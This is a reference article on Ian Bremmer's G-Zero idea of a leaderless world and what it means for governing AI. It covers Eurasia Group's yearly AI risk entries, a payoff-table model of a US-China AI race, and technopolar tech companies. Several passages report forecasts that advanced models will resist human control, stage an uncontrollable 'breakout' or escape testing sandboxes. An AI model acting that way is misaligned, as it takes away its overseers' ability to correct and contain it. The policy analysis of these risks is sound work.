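# Ian Bremmer's G-Zero Concept and Global AI Governance

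## What G-Zero means and where the idea came from

G-Zero is the American political scientist Ian Bremmer's name for a world in which no country or group of countries is both willing and able to set a global agenda and keep international order. He uses it to explain why governments handle shared problems badly, including financial crises, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Bremmer runs Eurasia Group, a consultancy he founded in 1998 that sells investors and companies analysis of how politics will affect them. He also founded the news outlet GZERO Media, and writes in *Who runs the world?*, the essay version of a TED Talk, that he named it after the concept.

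### The clubs that stopped working

The name "G-Zero" plays on the G7 and G20, groups in which governments negotiate over the world economy. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies: the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada. The G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. In January 2011, Bremmer and his head of research, David Gordon, ranked "the G-Zero" first in *Top Risks for 2011*, Eurasia Group's annual forecast of the year's ten main political risks. It placed above a crisis in Europe and provocations from North Korea.

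Bremmer published the full argument at the end of that month in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, with the economist Nouriel Roubini as co-author. *A G-Zero World* (Bremmer and Roubini, 2011) began with the 2008 financial crisis, which led the G20 to replace the G7. At the G20's first summits, in Washington in November 2008 and London in April 2009, the members agreed to loosen monetary and fiscal policy together, give the International Monetary Fund (IMF) more money to lend, and write new rules for financial institutions. Bremmer and Roubini attributed this success to fear, since every member faced the same danger at once. But the recovery was uneven. China and India, whose banks were less exposed to the crash, rebounded while unemployment in the United States stayed high, and the members' interests diverged. Before the Seoul summit of November 2010, Brazilian officials joined the Americans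 in complaining that China held its currency down. At the summit, Brazil's finance minister told the Americans that their own monetary easing amounted to much the same thing.

Bremmer and his co-author also saw no smaller club that could take over. They argued that a "G-2" of the United States and China would fail because China did not want the burdens of leadership, and that a "G-3" of the United States, Europe and Japan would fail because all three were occupied with problems at home. Bremmer later summarized the problem in a Harper's interview, *Every Nation for Itself*, saying that the G7 can function but no longer reflects the balance of power, while the G20 reflects it but cannot function.

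In 2012 he expanded the article into a book, *Every Nation for Itself*, which traces G-Zero to causes deeper than the 2008 crisis. In a talk of the same name, Bremmer (2012) called the crisis only the "proximate cause". More governments now have to be included in decisions, which slows them down even when the governments agree, and often they don't. In contrast to the journalist Fareed Zakaria's phrase "the rise of the rest", Bremmer speaks of "the rise of the different". Postwar Japan and Europe also rose, but as like-minded allies, whereas China has an authoritarian government and state-run capitalism. Meanwhile, many Americans have stopped believing that they gain from policing the world, America's allies have their own problems, and the rising powers have little experience of leading.

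### Willingness and ability

Fourteen years after its debut, the idea topped the list again, under the title "The G-Zero wins". Bremmer and Eurasia Group chairman Cliff Kupchan (2025) assessed each candidate for leadership. The United States has the power to lead but not the will. China has neither, because it lacks the legitimacy to attract followers, and a weak economy and Xi Jinping's concern with political control keep its leaders busy at home. Europe and Japan are too weak. Germany's government had just collapsed, France was in a long political crisis, and Japan's ruling party had lost its majority. The countries of the Global South share little beyond a wish for a more multipolar world. India, the most plausible leader among them, is still a lower-income country that builds ties mainly for its own benefit, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates lack the standing to push through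 global reforms.

This argument depends heavily on the United States, the only candidate for global leadership that is strong enough to lead but unwilling to. The other candidates are too weak, whether or not they want to lead.

G-Zero differs from multipolarity, anarchy and chaos. Carnegie Council's *2011 top risks and ethical decisions* (2011) explained the new term as "shorthand for a multi-polar world", and the confusion has lasted. Multipolarity means that several states have a lot of power, while G-Zero is about what powerful states do. After 1815 Europe had five great powers, none of them dominant, which met regularly to settle the continent's disputes. That was a multipolar order with joint leadership. Anarchy, in international relations scholarship, means only that no government stands above the states. This was as true in 1950 as in 2025, so it cannot explain a change between the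 two dates. Bremmer does not mean chaos either. World Politics Review's *The New Rules* described his G-Zero competition as worrisome "but hardly Hobbesian".

Bremmer takes the most trouble to separate G-Zero from the idea of American decline. In the 2012 talk he called the question of whether the United States was declining "narcissistic". He said the answer would change nothing that mattered, because either way the country was not going to bail out Europe, lead a global climate deal or remove Bashar al-Assad from power in Syria.

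The world can be leaderless even if the United States is still a hegemon, a state strong enough to set and enforce rules for the others. Leadership in Bremmer's definition requires both willingness and ability, so the absence of either is enough for a G-Zero. In 2025 Bremmer and Kupchan described the United States as "(still) the sole global hegemon" in the same report that declared the G-Zero victorious. In *What happens when no one's in charge*, a column on that report, Bremmer added that the country was in many ways more powerful than ever relative to allies and adversaries. The diagnosis has changed since 2011, when Bremmer and Roubini wrote that the United States lacked the resources to go on as the main provider of global public goods, meaning benefits that all countries enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for them. An election might end a shortage of will, though not a shortage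 of resources. Bremmer resists that inference and calls Donald Trump the main symptom and beneficiary of the problem, not its cause.

The meaning of "unwilling" is also less obvious than it looks for a country this active. Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) list record defence spending, strikes on Iran and the largest arms package ever sent to Taiwan. They do not count any of this as leadership, because Washington is pursuing its own interests, more unilaterally and less reliably than before. The distinction is fair, but it narrows the concept, because willingness to lead then means willingness to take on burdens for an order that also benefits others. Bremmer's vocabulary does not always make this clearer. In the TED Talk, he says there are no superpowers today because no country dominates every domain. The United States alone dominates security, economic power is spread among several players, and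 technology companies set the rules of the digital world. The phrase "sole global hegemon" is consistent with this only if it refers to military power.

### Geopolitical recession

Bremmer pairs G-Zero with the term "geopolitical recession", a period in which international institutions no longer match the real balance of power and so work badly. The term is an analogy with the bust phase of an economic cycle, though geopolitical cycles last decades or longer. G-Zero refers to the absence of a leader, while geopolitical recession refers to the state of the institutions that a leader would have to repair. In 2025, Bremmer and Kupchan gave the United Nations Security Council, the IMF and the World Bank as examples. The mismatch can be very slow to correct. Bremmer (2016) recalled in *After the G-Zero* that the US Congress took five years to ratify a reform that gave China and other emerging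 powers a larger say in the IMF.

Bremmer and Kupchan trace the recession to three causes. First, the West did not bring Russia into the American-led order after the Cold War, and a resentful Russia now works with North Korea and Iran to disrupt it. Second, the West brought China into that order, notably through the World Trade Organization, assuming that trade would make its government more liberal, but China grew rich and its government did not liberalise. Third, tens of millions of citizens in the rich democracies decided that globalisation had not served them and lost trust in their governments, leaving those governments less able and less willing to lead abroad.

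China fits the definition well, since its power has outgrown its place in the institutions. Russia fits it badly, because it holds a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council even though Bremmer and Kupchan call it a former great power in severe decline. If anything, the institutions give Russia more weight than its power warrants. Its grievance may well cause disorder, but not because the rules have failed to keep up with its strength. The third cause is different again, because it affects whether democratic governments will lead, which is the subject of G-Zero itself.

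On this account, governments have three ways out of a geopolitical recession. They can reform the existing institutions, build new ones that fit the balance of power, or tear down the old ones and impose new rules by force. Bremmer and Kupchan saw all three under way in 2025, with most of the effort going into the third.

### What might come after

In *The United States and China in a G-Zero World*, an excerpt from the 2012 book, Bremmer wrote of G-Zero, "It's a period of transition that will give way to something else." He guessed in an Asia Society interview, *Ian Bremmer and the New 'Regional World Order'*, that it would last another five to twenty years. In the book, what replaces it depends on whether the United States and China act as partners or enemies and whether other countries are strong enough to matter independently, which gives four possible outcomes.

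| | Other countries weak | Other countries strong |
|---|---|---|
| **US and China cooperate** | A G2: the two run the world together | A concert: a G20 that works |
| **US and China clash** | "Cold War 2.0", fought mainly with economic weapons | A "world of regions", with local leaders and no global one |

Stewart (2012) reports that Bremmer thought a world of regions was the most likely outcome and a new cold war the second most likely. Stewart wrote the review, *In A G-Zero World, It's Every Nation For Itself*, for the Carnegie Council, of which Bremmer was a trustee. Stewart also describes a fifth possibility, the "G-Subzero", in which states lose authority and power passes to local governments, gangs and militants.

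The grid is useful mainly because it shows what would count as the end of G-Zero. Either a working G2 or a concert would end it. The world of regions is a harder case because it also has no global leader, and it is hard to see how an observer would tell it from a long-lasting G-Zero. Events have not followed either axis neatly. In 2026 Bremmer and Kupchan expected at least a year of relative calm between Washington and Beijing, without anything resembling joint leadership. They also dismissed the idea that great powers would divide the globe into spheres of influence, arguing that power is now spread over too many domains and actors for anyone to hold a sphere together.

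### From trade quarrels to the risk of war

Bremmer's definition of G-Zero has barely changed since 2011, but the dangers he associates with it have changed. The original article was about economics. Bremmer and Roubini expected conflict over macroeconomic coordination, financial regulation, trade and climate policy. They set military matters aside because rivalry there was nothing new, but they thought commerce, where everyone can gain, was now becoming as competitive as defence.

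*5 Signs We're in a 'G-Zero Era' With No World Leadership* (Bremmer, 2017), published in the first year of Trump's first term, cited as evidence Brexit, Trump's hesitation over Article 5 (NATO's promise of mutual defence), the decision of Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states to cut ties with Qatar, and the American withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact. In 2025, Bremmer and Kupchan gave war more prominence. They put the risk of a generational crisis, "even a new global war", higher than at any point in their lifetimes, and compared the moment to the 1930s and the early Cold War.

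In the 2026 list, which ranks a "US political revolution" first, the United States has gone from being absent to "unwinding its own global order". Bremmer and Kupchan say its retreat from cooperation will deepen the G-Zero. Yet they class "deglobalization" as a red herring, their term for a fear they consider overblown. They say Washington no longer wants to lead an open trading system, but other countries have strong reasons to save what is left of it and are signing agreements with one another. So in trade, where Bremmer first applied the G-Zero idea, they now expect a good deal of cooperation to continue without a leader.

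### Does cooperation need a leader?

A G-Zero world is dangerous only if governments cannot cooperate without a leader. Bremmer has usually assumed that they cannot, or at least not enough. According to Stewart, the 2012 book starts from the premise that global problems need a dominant power able to "enforce compromise". Bremmer and Roubini wrote that the world economy had always relied on a hegemon, first Britain and then the United States, to provide the security that free markets require. This is the standard public goods argument. In the excerpt from his book, Bremmer says that governments avoid costs and risks until they are convinced that no one else will take them on. If each government waits for the others, none acts, unless one country is so large that it gains even from acting alone.

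The classic statement of the case is *The World in Depression* (1973), by the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country would stabilise the system by keeping its market open to goods that others could not sell, lending abroad when private lenders withdrew, and supplying cash in a panic. "In 1929 the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't," he wrote. Bremmer's definition is little more than a general version of this sentence, and it includes both ability and willingness.

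Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, gave the standard reply in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that a hegemon helps to set up international institutions, but argued that governments have their own reasons to keep them once they exist. Institutions let governments see what the others are doing and make each new agreement easier to reach than it would be from scratch. They also bring the same parties together repeatedly, so one that cheats today does worse in later dealings. This cooperation needs some shared interests but no enforcer, and Keohane worked out his argument mainly for the rich market economies, which had many interests in common. Bremmer's "rise of the different" directly challenges the argument's reliance on shared interests.

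In *The System Worked*, Daniel Drezner (2014), a professor of international politics, named Bremmer and Roubini among the pessimists he meant to answer, and compared the aftermath of the 2008 crisis with the Great Depression. The initial shock was worse in 2008, when trade fell more than twice as far. But four years later, world industrial output was 10 percent above its level at the start of the recession, whereas four years after the crash of 1929 it was at two-thirds of its earlier level. World output shrank by 0.59 percent in 2009 and then grew by 5.22 percent in 2010. Governments also agreed on tougher bank rules, known as Basel III, and shifted some voting power in the old institutions towards emerging economies. Drezner called the result "good enough" governance and said that critics compare the present with a golden age that never existed. Even in the late 1940s, at the height of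 its power, the United States failed to ratify the charter of a proposed International Trade Organization.

This is a serious objection to the 2011 article, which described the G20 as already an arena of conflict. It is a much weaker objection to the premise that cooperation needs a leader, because Drezner attributes much of the system's success to American leadership. The dollar remained the world's reserve currency, and Washington rescued its banks, spent heavily and cut interest rates. Britain, by contrast, had held only 4 percent of the world's gold during the Depression. Drezner's comparison of finance and trade also seems to fit Kindleberger's view. Cooperation was strong in finance, where American power held up. The global response was more muted in trade, where the American share of world imports had fallen from 18.1 to 12.3 percent in a decade and Washington did little. Drezner also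 credits a surviving consensus in favour of open markets, which owes less to anyone's leadership. He rejects Bremmer and Roubini's explanation, a shared sense of emergency, because the emergency of the 1930s produced no lasting cooperation.

Bremmer could therefore accept most of Drezner's evidence and say that it shows what the world stands to lose when the United States stops leading. His own statements have been more mixed. In 2012 he advised governments to give up on global summits and form small groups of like-minded countries, "coalitions of the willing", for trade, climate and cyber security. His model was the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Trump pulled the United States out of it five years later, which seems to support Kindleberger, but the eleven remaining members signed a revised version without Washington in 2018. In his 2016 paper Bremmer moved further towards Keohane's position.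 He argued that the postwar institutions could survive if they made room for emerging powers and worked beside newer bodies such as the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, though he wrote that this "requires goodwill". By 2025 he and Kupchan saw no prospect of peaceful reform.

The record since 2008 supports only a weaker version of the premise. Governments can keep up existing arrangements without a leader, at least for a while and at least in trade. Starting new ones is harder, and Keohane conceded that hegemons matter most at that stage. Even Drezner, an optimist, found no international regime at all in one new field, cybercrime.

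## Why Eurasia Group expects a leaderless world to leave AI ungoverned

If starting new rules is harder than maintaining old ones, artificial intelligence should be a hard case, because governments had almost no international rules for it when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Eurasia Group has put AI on its Top Risks list every January since. It ranked "Weapons of Mass Disruption" third in 2023, "Ungoverned AI" fourth in 2024, "AI unbound" eighth in 2025 and "AI eats its users" eighth in 2026. The four entries warn of different things but share an argument, which Bremmer and his colleagues never set out step by step. It runs roughly as follows.

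1. AI's dangers cross borders, so rules that bind only some countries or companies fail.
2. Rules that bind everyone need someone to broker and enforce them.
3. In a G-Zero world, no country or group of countries is both willing and able to do this.
4. So AI stays largely ungoverned, and its risks grow as it becomes more capable.

### How well the premises hold

Patchy rules work least well for open-source models, which anyone can download. In 2025 Bremmer and Kupchan pointed out that a person with basic technical skills could run a sophisticated language model, often one with few safety features, on a home computer. Users can also pass copies directly to one another, so a ban in one country does little once a developer in another has released the model.

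Other dangers are easier to handle at home. A government that wants to stop chatbots from manipulating teenagers can regulate the chatbots offered in its own country. Even for the most powerful models, a local rule may do much to reduce the risks if it applies in the right place. Bremmer and Kupchan seem to accept this, because they regretted the defeat of SB-1047, a California bill that would have made developers assess the risks of any model costing more than $100 million to train before releasing it. They wrote that no other American state had the clout to do as much about extreme risks. California has that clout because so many leading developers work there. If the bill could have reduced extreme risks, then rules need to reach only the developers of the most powerful models rather than the whole world. The first premise becomes more convincing as more countries and companies learn to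 build such models.

The second premise combines brokering with enforcing, and events in 2023 suggest that brokering is easier. Eurasia Group's "Ungoverned AI" lists that year's achievements. The United States, China and most of the G20 signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit hosted by Britain. America's leading AI companies promised the White House that they would follow voluntary standards, the European Union agreed on its AI Act, and the United Nations set up an advisory group with Bremmer as a member. Britain, a middling power, could get Washington and Beijing to sign the same declaration but couldn't make them act on it, because it isn't binding. The AI Act is binding, but only for companies that do business in the EU.

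GZERO Media's *Making rules for AI … before it’s too late* summarizes an essay in which Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, say that existing laws will not work for AI. If they are right, governments have to create new rules, and even Keohane thought a hegemon mattered most at that stage.

The United States and China have dominated AI, so the ability to lead is less of a problem here than in most fields. The argument rests mainly on unwillingness to lead. In *The key forces now shaping markets and geopolitics*, Bremmer (2026) called the United States "a fundamentally unreliable actor". Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) wrote that AI comes with "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination", and that there will be no "committee to save the world" in the next global crisis. *Time* magazine used that phrase in 1999 for three American officials who fought the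 Asian financial crisis.

### Four causes, and how many need a missing leader

"Ungoverned AI" contains Eurasia Group's fullest account of why rules fall behind, and it does not mention G-Zero. It names four causes.

Governments disagree about policy and about which institutions should be in charge, so they settle for the few measures that they can all accept and that technology companies do not see as a threat to their business. Eurasia Group expected this to produce haphazard testing of models, no agreement on open-source AI, and no duty to study a tool's effects on the public before releasing it. It welcomed the idea of a scientific panel for AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but noted that the climate panel has not solved climate change.

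One reason Eurasia Group gave was inertia. Leaders have limited attention, and the firm expected them to go back to wars and the economy once AI stopped being "the current thing". It thought only a major crisis would bring them back to AI.

**Defection** means breaking an agreement, or refusing to join it, to gain while others hold back. The agreements of 2023 were non-binding, and as the technology improved, governments seeking an advantage over rivals and companies seeking profit would have more to gain by ignoring them.

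Eurasia Group estimated that AI capabilities double about every six months, three times as fast as Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for the improvement of computer chips. At that rate, if a law took two years to pass, the systems it covered would by then be sixteen times as capable as those its drafters had in mind.

Defection is the problem that depends most directly on the lack of a global leader. A strong and willing leader could punish governments that broke their word, or make membership worth more than cheating. But some defection can be stopped without one, because a company's own government can keep it from dropping its voluntary commitments.

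The lack of a global leader only partly explains the political obstacles to governing AI. A leading country can press reluctant governments to accept more than they want to, as the United States often did after 1945, but it may be just as reluctant as they are to upset its own companies. In 2025, Bremmer and Kupchan still expected the United States to go without a comprehensive AI law, and that is a failure of domestic politics.

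Inertia and the speed of the technology would largely remain obstacles to governing AI even if the world had a hegemon. A hegemon's leaders also have wars and elections to think about, and its legislature is no faster than anyone else's. Inertia has also become a doubtful explanation, because political attention has returned to AI without producing rules. *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (Bremmer, 2026) examined why AI had become one of the most politically charged issues in America while almost nobody was governing it. Speed depends partly on how hard companies and governments choose to push, so a leader able to calm the race might also slow the technology, but it would do so by preventing defection.

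Eurasia Group's summary of the problem also gives leadership a small role. It thought the technology itself could not be contained and that governments should instead constrain the incentives driving it, which it listed as "capitalism, geopolitics, human ingenuity". Of these, only geopolitics has much to do with whether the world has a leader.

### The link to G-Zero in "AI unbound"

A year later, Bremmer and Kupchan tied AI to the G-Zero explicitly. After recalling the four causes, they wrote that the decline in global cooperation, a result of the leadership vacuum, "compounds these risks". "Compounds" is accurate, because most of the weakening of safeguards they described was domestic. Trump had promised to repeal the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which included safety testing for high-risk systems. His advisers from Silicon Valley saw such safeguards as obstacles in the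 competition with China. European officials were having second thoughts about their own AI Act, and the organisers of the next AI Safety Summit, in Paris, had renamed it the "AI Action Summit".

The leadership vacuum made this worse in three ways. Bremmer and Kupchan expected Trump to dismantle the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, through which the two sides coordinated AI policy, and to step back from joint work in the G7. They thought technical cooperation between national AI safety institutes would probably survive. Most developing countries cared more about access to AI than about limiting its risks. Bremmer and Kupchan saw the US-China relationship as the biggest danger. The two governments had begun talks on AI safety under Biden, and needed more than a year just to agree to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both wanted to avoid a catastrophe and to keep dangerous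 capabilities from spreading. But they distrusted each other, especially over advanced technology, so meaningful agreements were unlikely and the race to build the most capable models would speed up.

Bremmer and Kupchan did not expect governments to impose serious constraints on AI. They concluded that such limits would probably come only when developers ran short of data, computing power, energy or money.

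### Race or restrain

Game theory can help explain why two governments might race even though both would be better off holding back. Suppose two powers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. The numbers are this reference's own illustration, not Eurasia Group's. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
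| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so racing is what game theory calls a dominant strategy. Both powers race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a power that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

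If an enforcer takes 2 from any power that races, a lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get by restraining itself. When both race, each gets 0, less than the 1 it would get by being the only one to show restraint. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the other power does. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, provided the enforcer always catches racers. If it catches them only half the time, a penalty of 2 lowers their payoff by 1 on average, which exactly cancels the gain from racing. An enforcer therefore needs good information as well as power.

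The United States and China are the most likely enforcers of AI rules, but they are also the countries racing to develop AI. Suppose Washington could impose the penalty on China but exempted itself. China would then show restraint while the United States raced, and the payoffs would be 4 for the United States and 1 for China. Beijing would reasonably see this as a way to lose the race. To enforce restraint on both sides, a hegemon would have to bind itself too and accept a payoff of 3 instead of 4. Few hegemons would do that, so an end to the G-Zero would help with AI only if the new leader was unusually willing to limit its own companies.

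The problem changes if the lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a country that rushes ahead is likely to suffer an accident of its own. If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too, with 3 against 2.5, but if B races, A still does better by racing, with 2 against 1. Mutual restraint is therefore stable without any enforcer, as long as each power trusts the other. If A puts the chance that B restrains at *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A does better by restraining when *p* is above two-thirds.

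Bremmer and Kupchan's emphasis on distrust fits this second version, because in the original even perfect trust would change nothing. Their remark that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe fits it too. If they are right about that, the world may need an enforcer less than it needs ways for the two rivals to check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 without anyone to enforce the deal, and used satellites to watch for cheating. AI is harder to inspect, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not the model a data centre is training.

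### What Washington and Beijing think they are playing

Cooperation on AI depends heavily on what officials believe a lone winner would gain. In July 2026 Trump told reporters that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quoted the remark in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) and argued that such zero-sum thinking is worrying for a technology with such extreme risks. Trump's view also weakens Keohane's reason for governments to keep their promises, because if the first to finish wins for good, the loser can't retaliate later.

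Chinese officials expressed two different fears in September 2026. According to Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the country's internet regulator warned that frontier models could escape from "sandboxes", the closed environments where developers test them. The minister was describing a threat from a rival, but American officials could share the regulator's worry. Such a belief would lower the expected reward for racing alone.

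At Davos in January, Bremmer raised the prospect of an "AI Cuban missile crisis type moment" between the two countries, as GZERO Media's *Will AI change the balance of power in the world?* (2026) reports. In late September, he thought they were heading for confrontation instead of cooperation (Bremmer, 2026, *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further in GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), warning that an unchecked race between them would end in catastrophe for all of humankind. The Cuban comparison also offers some hope, because the 1962 crisis led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and, within a year, a partial ban on nuclear tests. Eurasia Group likewise expected only a major crisis to restore leaders' attention to AI.

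Some of the racers want restraint. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes a September essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which called on developers to slow down, companies in democracies to share safety standards, and governments to "coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible". Ferguson, a historian, treats the call as a lapse of reason in a moment of public alarm. It looks more reasonable beside the first payoff table. A racer who expects everyone to race gets 2 and would prefer rules that give everyone 3, but has no reason to slow down alone.

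### The harms, from fake news to lonely users

Eurasia Group's 2023 entry, "Weapons of Mass Disruption", a title generated by ChatGPT, focused on threats to democracy. GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer* recounts Bremmer's complaint that American social media and technology companies had turned the United States from the top exporter of democracy into the main exporter of tools that undermine it.

Disinformation was still the first danger in the 2024 entry. Four billion people were due to vote that year, and Eurasia Group thought AI-made and algorithm-driven falsehoods were more likely than anything else to set off a crisis in global democracy. It expected Russia and others to use generative AI to sway elections. It also expected armies to use faked pictures and recordings in war, which could push a leader into a hasty decision. In its main example, Kremlin propagandists used AI to help spread false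 stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and Republican lawmakers then cited the stories as reasons to refuse Ukraine more aid. The example shows how such falsehoods can reach people in power, but not that they changed any lawmaker's vote. Eurasia Group also conceded that much wartime misinformation had spread without AI.

Eurasia Group also warned of proliferation in 2024. It expected more countries and companies to obtain powerful AI, including models built for intelligence and military work, and open-source tools to help "rogue actors" develop new weapons. This harm best fits the claim that patchy rules fail, because one careless supplier can undo everyone else's caution.

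By 2025 Bremmer and Kupchan were more worried about accidents and loss of control. New models could pursue goals with little supervision, and they expected the most advanced to show "increasing signs of resistance to human control". Companies and governments were meanwhile connecting AI to hospitals, financial markets, infrastructure and weapons, where mistakes do the most harm. A system told to make supply chains efficient might cause shortages of essential goods. Several trading programs, each sensible by itself, might react to one another and crash a market. The most extreme risk was an uncontrollable AI "breakout". Competition adds to these risks by shortening the time for testing, but the supply-chain and trading failures could happen in a single country with no foreign rival.

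In its 2026 entry, Eurasia Group remained optimistic about AI but thought the technology could not meet investors' expectations soon enough. Models still made things up and were brilliant at some tasks but unreliable at others, and only about 10 percent of American firms were then using AI to produce goods and services. Companies that had raised hundreds of billions of dollars would need revenue quickly, and some would copy social media's methods, "only faster and at greater scale". In the NDTV interview *AI Increasing Productivity In Sectors But Poses Risks*, Bremmer said that companies were releasing AI into society without testing it, and that it was dangerous for a program to befriend people. He linked such products to suicides and radicalisation.

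He also told NDTV that effective governance was absent because "everyone is racing". The G-Zero explanation is weak for this harm. A government can order a company to change how its chatbot treats customers without the agreement of China or any other country. Fear of falling behind a rival may make it hesitate, but rules on advertising or on AI companions for children would do little to slow frontier research. The G-Zero explanation fits the dangers Eurasia Group chose for 2024 and 2025 much better than the one it chose for 2026.

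### Bremmer on extinction

In September 2026, warnings that AI might wipe out humanity made headlines. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces them to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), then estimated that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Amodei called for a slowdown days later.

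Bremmer (2026), in *The AI risks being ignored*, suggested that the dangers in the headlines might not be the ones worth worrying about. Two days later he published a column, *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*, whose full title adds that the answer depends on whom you ask and when. His main claim, in GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026), is that AI probably will not end the world on its own, and that the bigger risk may be that it helps humans start a catastrophe they cannot control. On his programme that week, in GZERO Media's *How AI could make the next global catastrophe easier* (2026), he and the journalist Annie Jacobsen discussed biological weapons, which become easier to make as AI gives more people access to expert knowledge. He discussed human misuse again at a United Nations panel, the subject of GZERO Media's *The real risk of AI is how humans use it* (2026).

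This shifts the emphasis from the "breakout" of 2025 and makes the governance problem larger. Governments trying to prevent misuse would have to worry about everyone who can obtain a capable model, not just the few frontier developers they would have to supervise to prevent a loss of control.

Bremmer and the people he was answering may disagree more about priorities than about the odds. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at slightly over 10 percent also believes that AI probably will not end the world. Gunitsky, a political scientist, says such percentages express personal confidence, since there are no past cases from which to calculate them. He does not think this makes the danger unreal, and argues that even tiny odds deserve discussion when the loss would be so great. By that standard, the fact that AI probably will not end the world is a weak reason to focus on other risks. Bremmer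 has a better reason, which is that people who already want to do harm can misuse AI even if it has no aims of its own.

By the end of November, Bremmer had turned to slower changes. In *How AI is changing what it means to be human*, Bremmer (2026) asked how far people want to integrate AI into themselves, and what they will value if it frees them from productive work. He warned that if societies do not face these questions, "we are in service to the technology". He said that governments, companies, schools and families were all struggling to keep up. This is again the problem of technological speed, which a hegemon would not solve for a school or a family.

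## Technology companies as powers and the institutions Bremmer proposes

Bremmer thinks governments struggle to control AI partly because they no longer hold all the power. In his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Technopolar Moment", he argued that a handful of technology companies had come to rival states in geopolitical influence. He calls the emerging order "technopolar", meaning that, in the domains they run, companies hold powers that once belonged to states. In *Technopolarity* (2023), Eurasia Group counts Amazon, Apple, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent among these companies.

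### The technopolar order

Bremmer's main example in 2021 was the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. In his summary of the essay, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he wrote that Congress and the courts were powerless to respond. Without instruction from any government, Facebook and Twitter removed Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used to organise.

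Bremmer sees two sources of this power. The companies created the digital spaces where people spend more and more of their lives, so they write the rules there, and their algorithms shape what people see and believe. They also supply much of what a modern society runs on, such as cloud computing, payment systems and, increasingly, national security. When Russian hackers broke into US government agencies in 2020, he noted, Microsoft found them before the National Security Agency did. The security company FireEye raised the alarm even earlier, which also supports his argument. He accepts that the East India Company and the American robber barons had great influence too, but says they worked in physical space and through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge.

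He also sorted the companies by what they wanted. Globalists such as Apple wanted governments to leave them alone so they could sell everywhere. National champions such as Microsoft aligned themselves with their home state. Techno-utopians, mostly founders such as Elon Musk, hoped that technology would make the nation-state obsolete. Bremmer expected the outcome to depend on which outlook prevailed. It could be a technology cold war between the United States and China, a global digital order run by companies, or a world in which companies displaced states.

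By the time he wrote *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), he thought that none of the three had quite come about. Companies had grown stronger. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, kept Ukraine online through its Starlink satellites after Russia invaded in 2022. Musk then refused to extend the service to occupied Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack, despite the Pentagon's appeals on Ukraine's behalf. But governments had also grown more assertive. American export controls and tariffs hurt the globalists and rewarded the national champions. China's Communist Party went furthest, taking full control of the technology sector after a crackdown in 2020 on Jack Ma of Alibaba. Even the largest Chinese firms now operate only as long as Xi Jinping allows.

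In the United States, by contrast, Bremmer saw some techno-utopians trying to capture the state after giving up on escaping it. AI, space flight and biotechnology need government backing to grow, which made influence in Washington more valuable. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and a Republican Congress in 2024. He then ran the Department of Government Efficiency, which purged tens of thousands of civil servants and collected confidential data on millions of Americans. Bremmer now expects a world split between a technopolar United States and a state-run China, with most other countries under pressure to pick one. The paradox in his title is that technologies early internet enthusiasts expected to spread power are helping to concentrate it.

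Bremmer concedes more in this revision than he acknowledges. In 2021 he distinguished technology companies from the robber barons because the companies did not have to work through governments, but in 2025 his leading example of their power was a businessman who worked through a government.

### What states can still do

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied to the 2021 essay that he expected states to prevail over technology companies. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) quotes his main points. He argues that companies get privileges such as limited liability from governments, and that only states can legitimately use force. He also notes that the Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not buy the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales.

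Drezner rejected the idea more bluntly in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*. He pointed out that Beijing had prevented the sale of TikTok to an American firm, and that Washington had restricted chip exports to China even though this hurt Apple and Intel. He also noted that Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and could not ignore the European Union's rules for it. Keohane and Joseph Nye had drawn attention to the power of multinational companies half a century earlier, Drezner recalled, and decades of later research showed that these companies had not transformed world politics.

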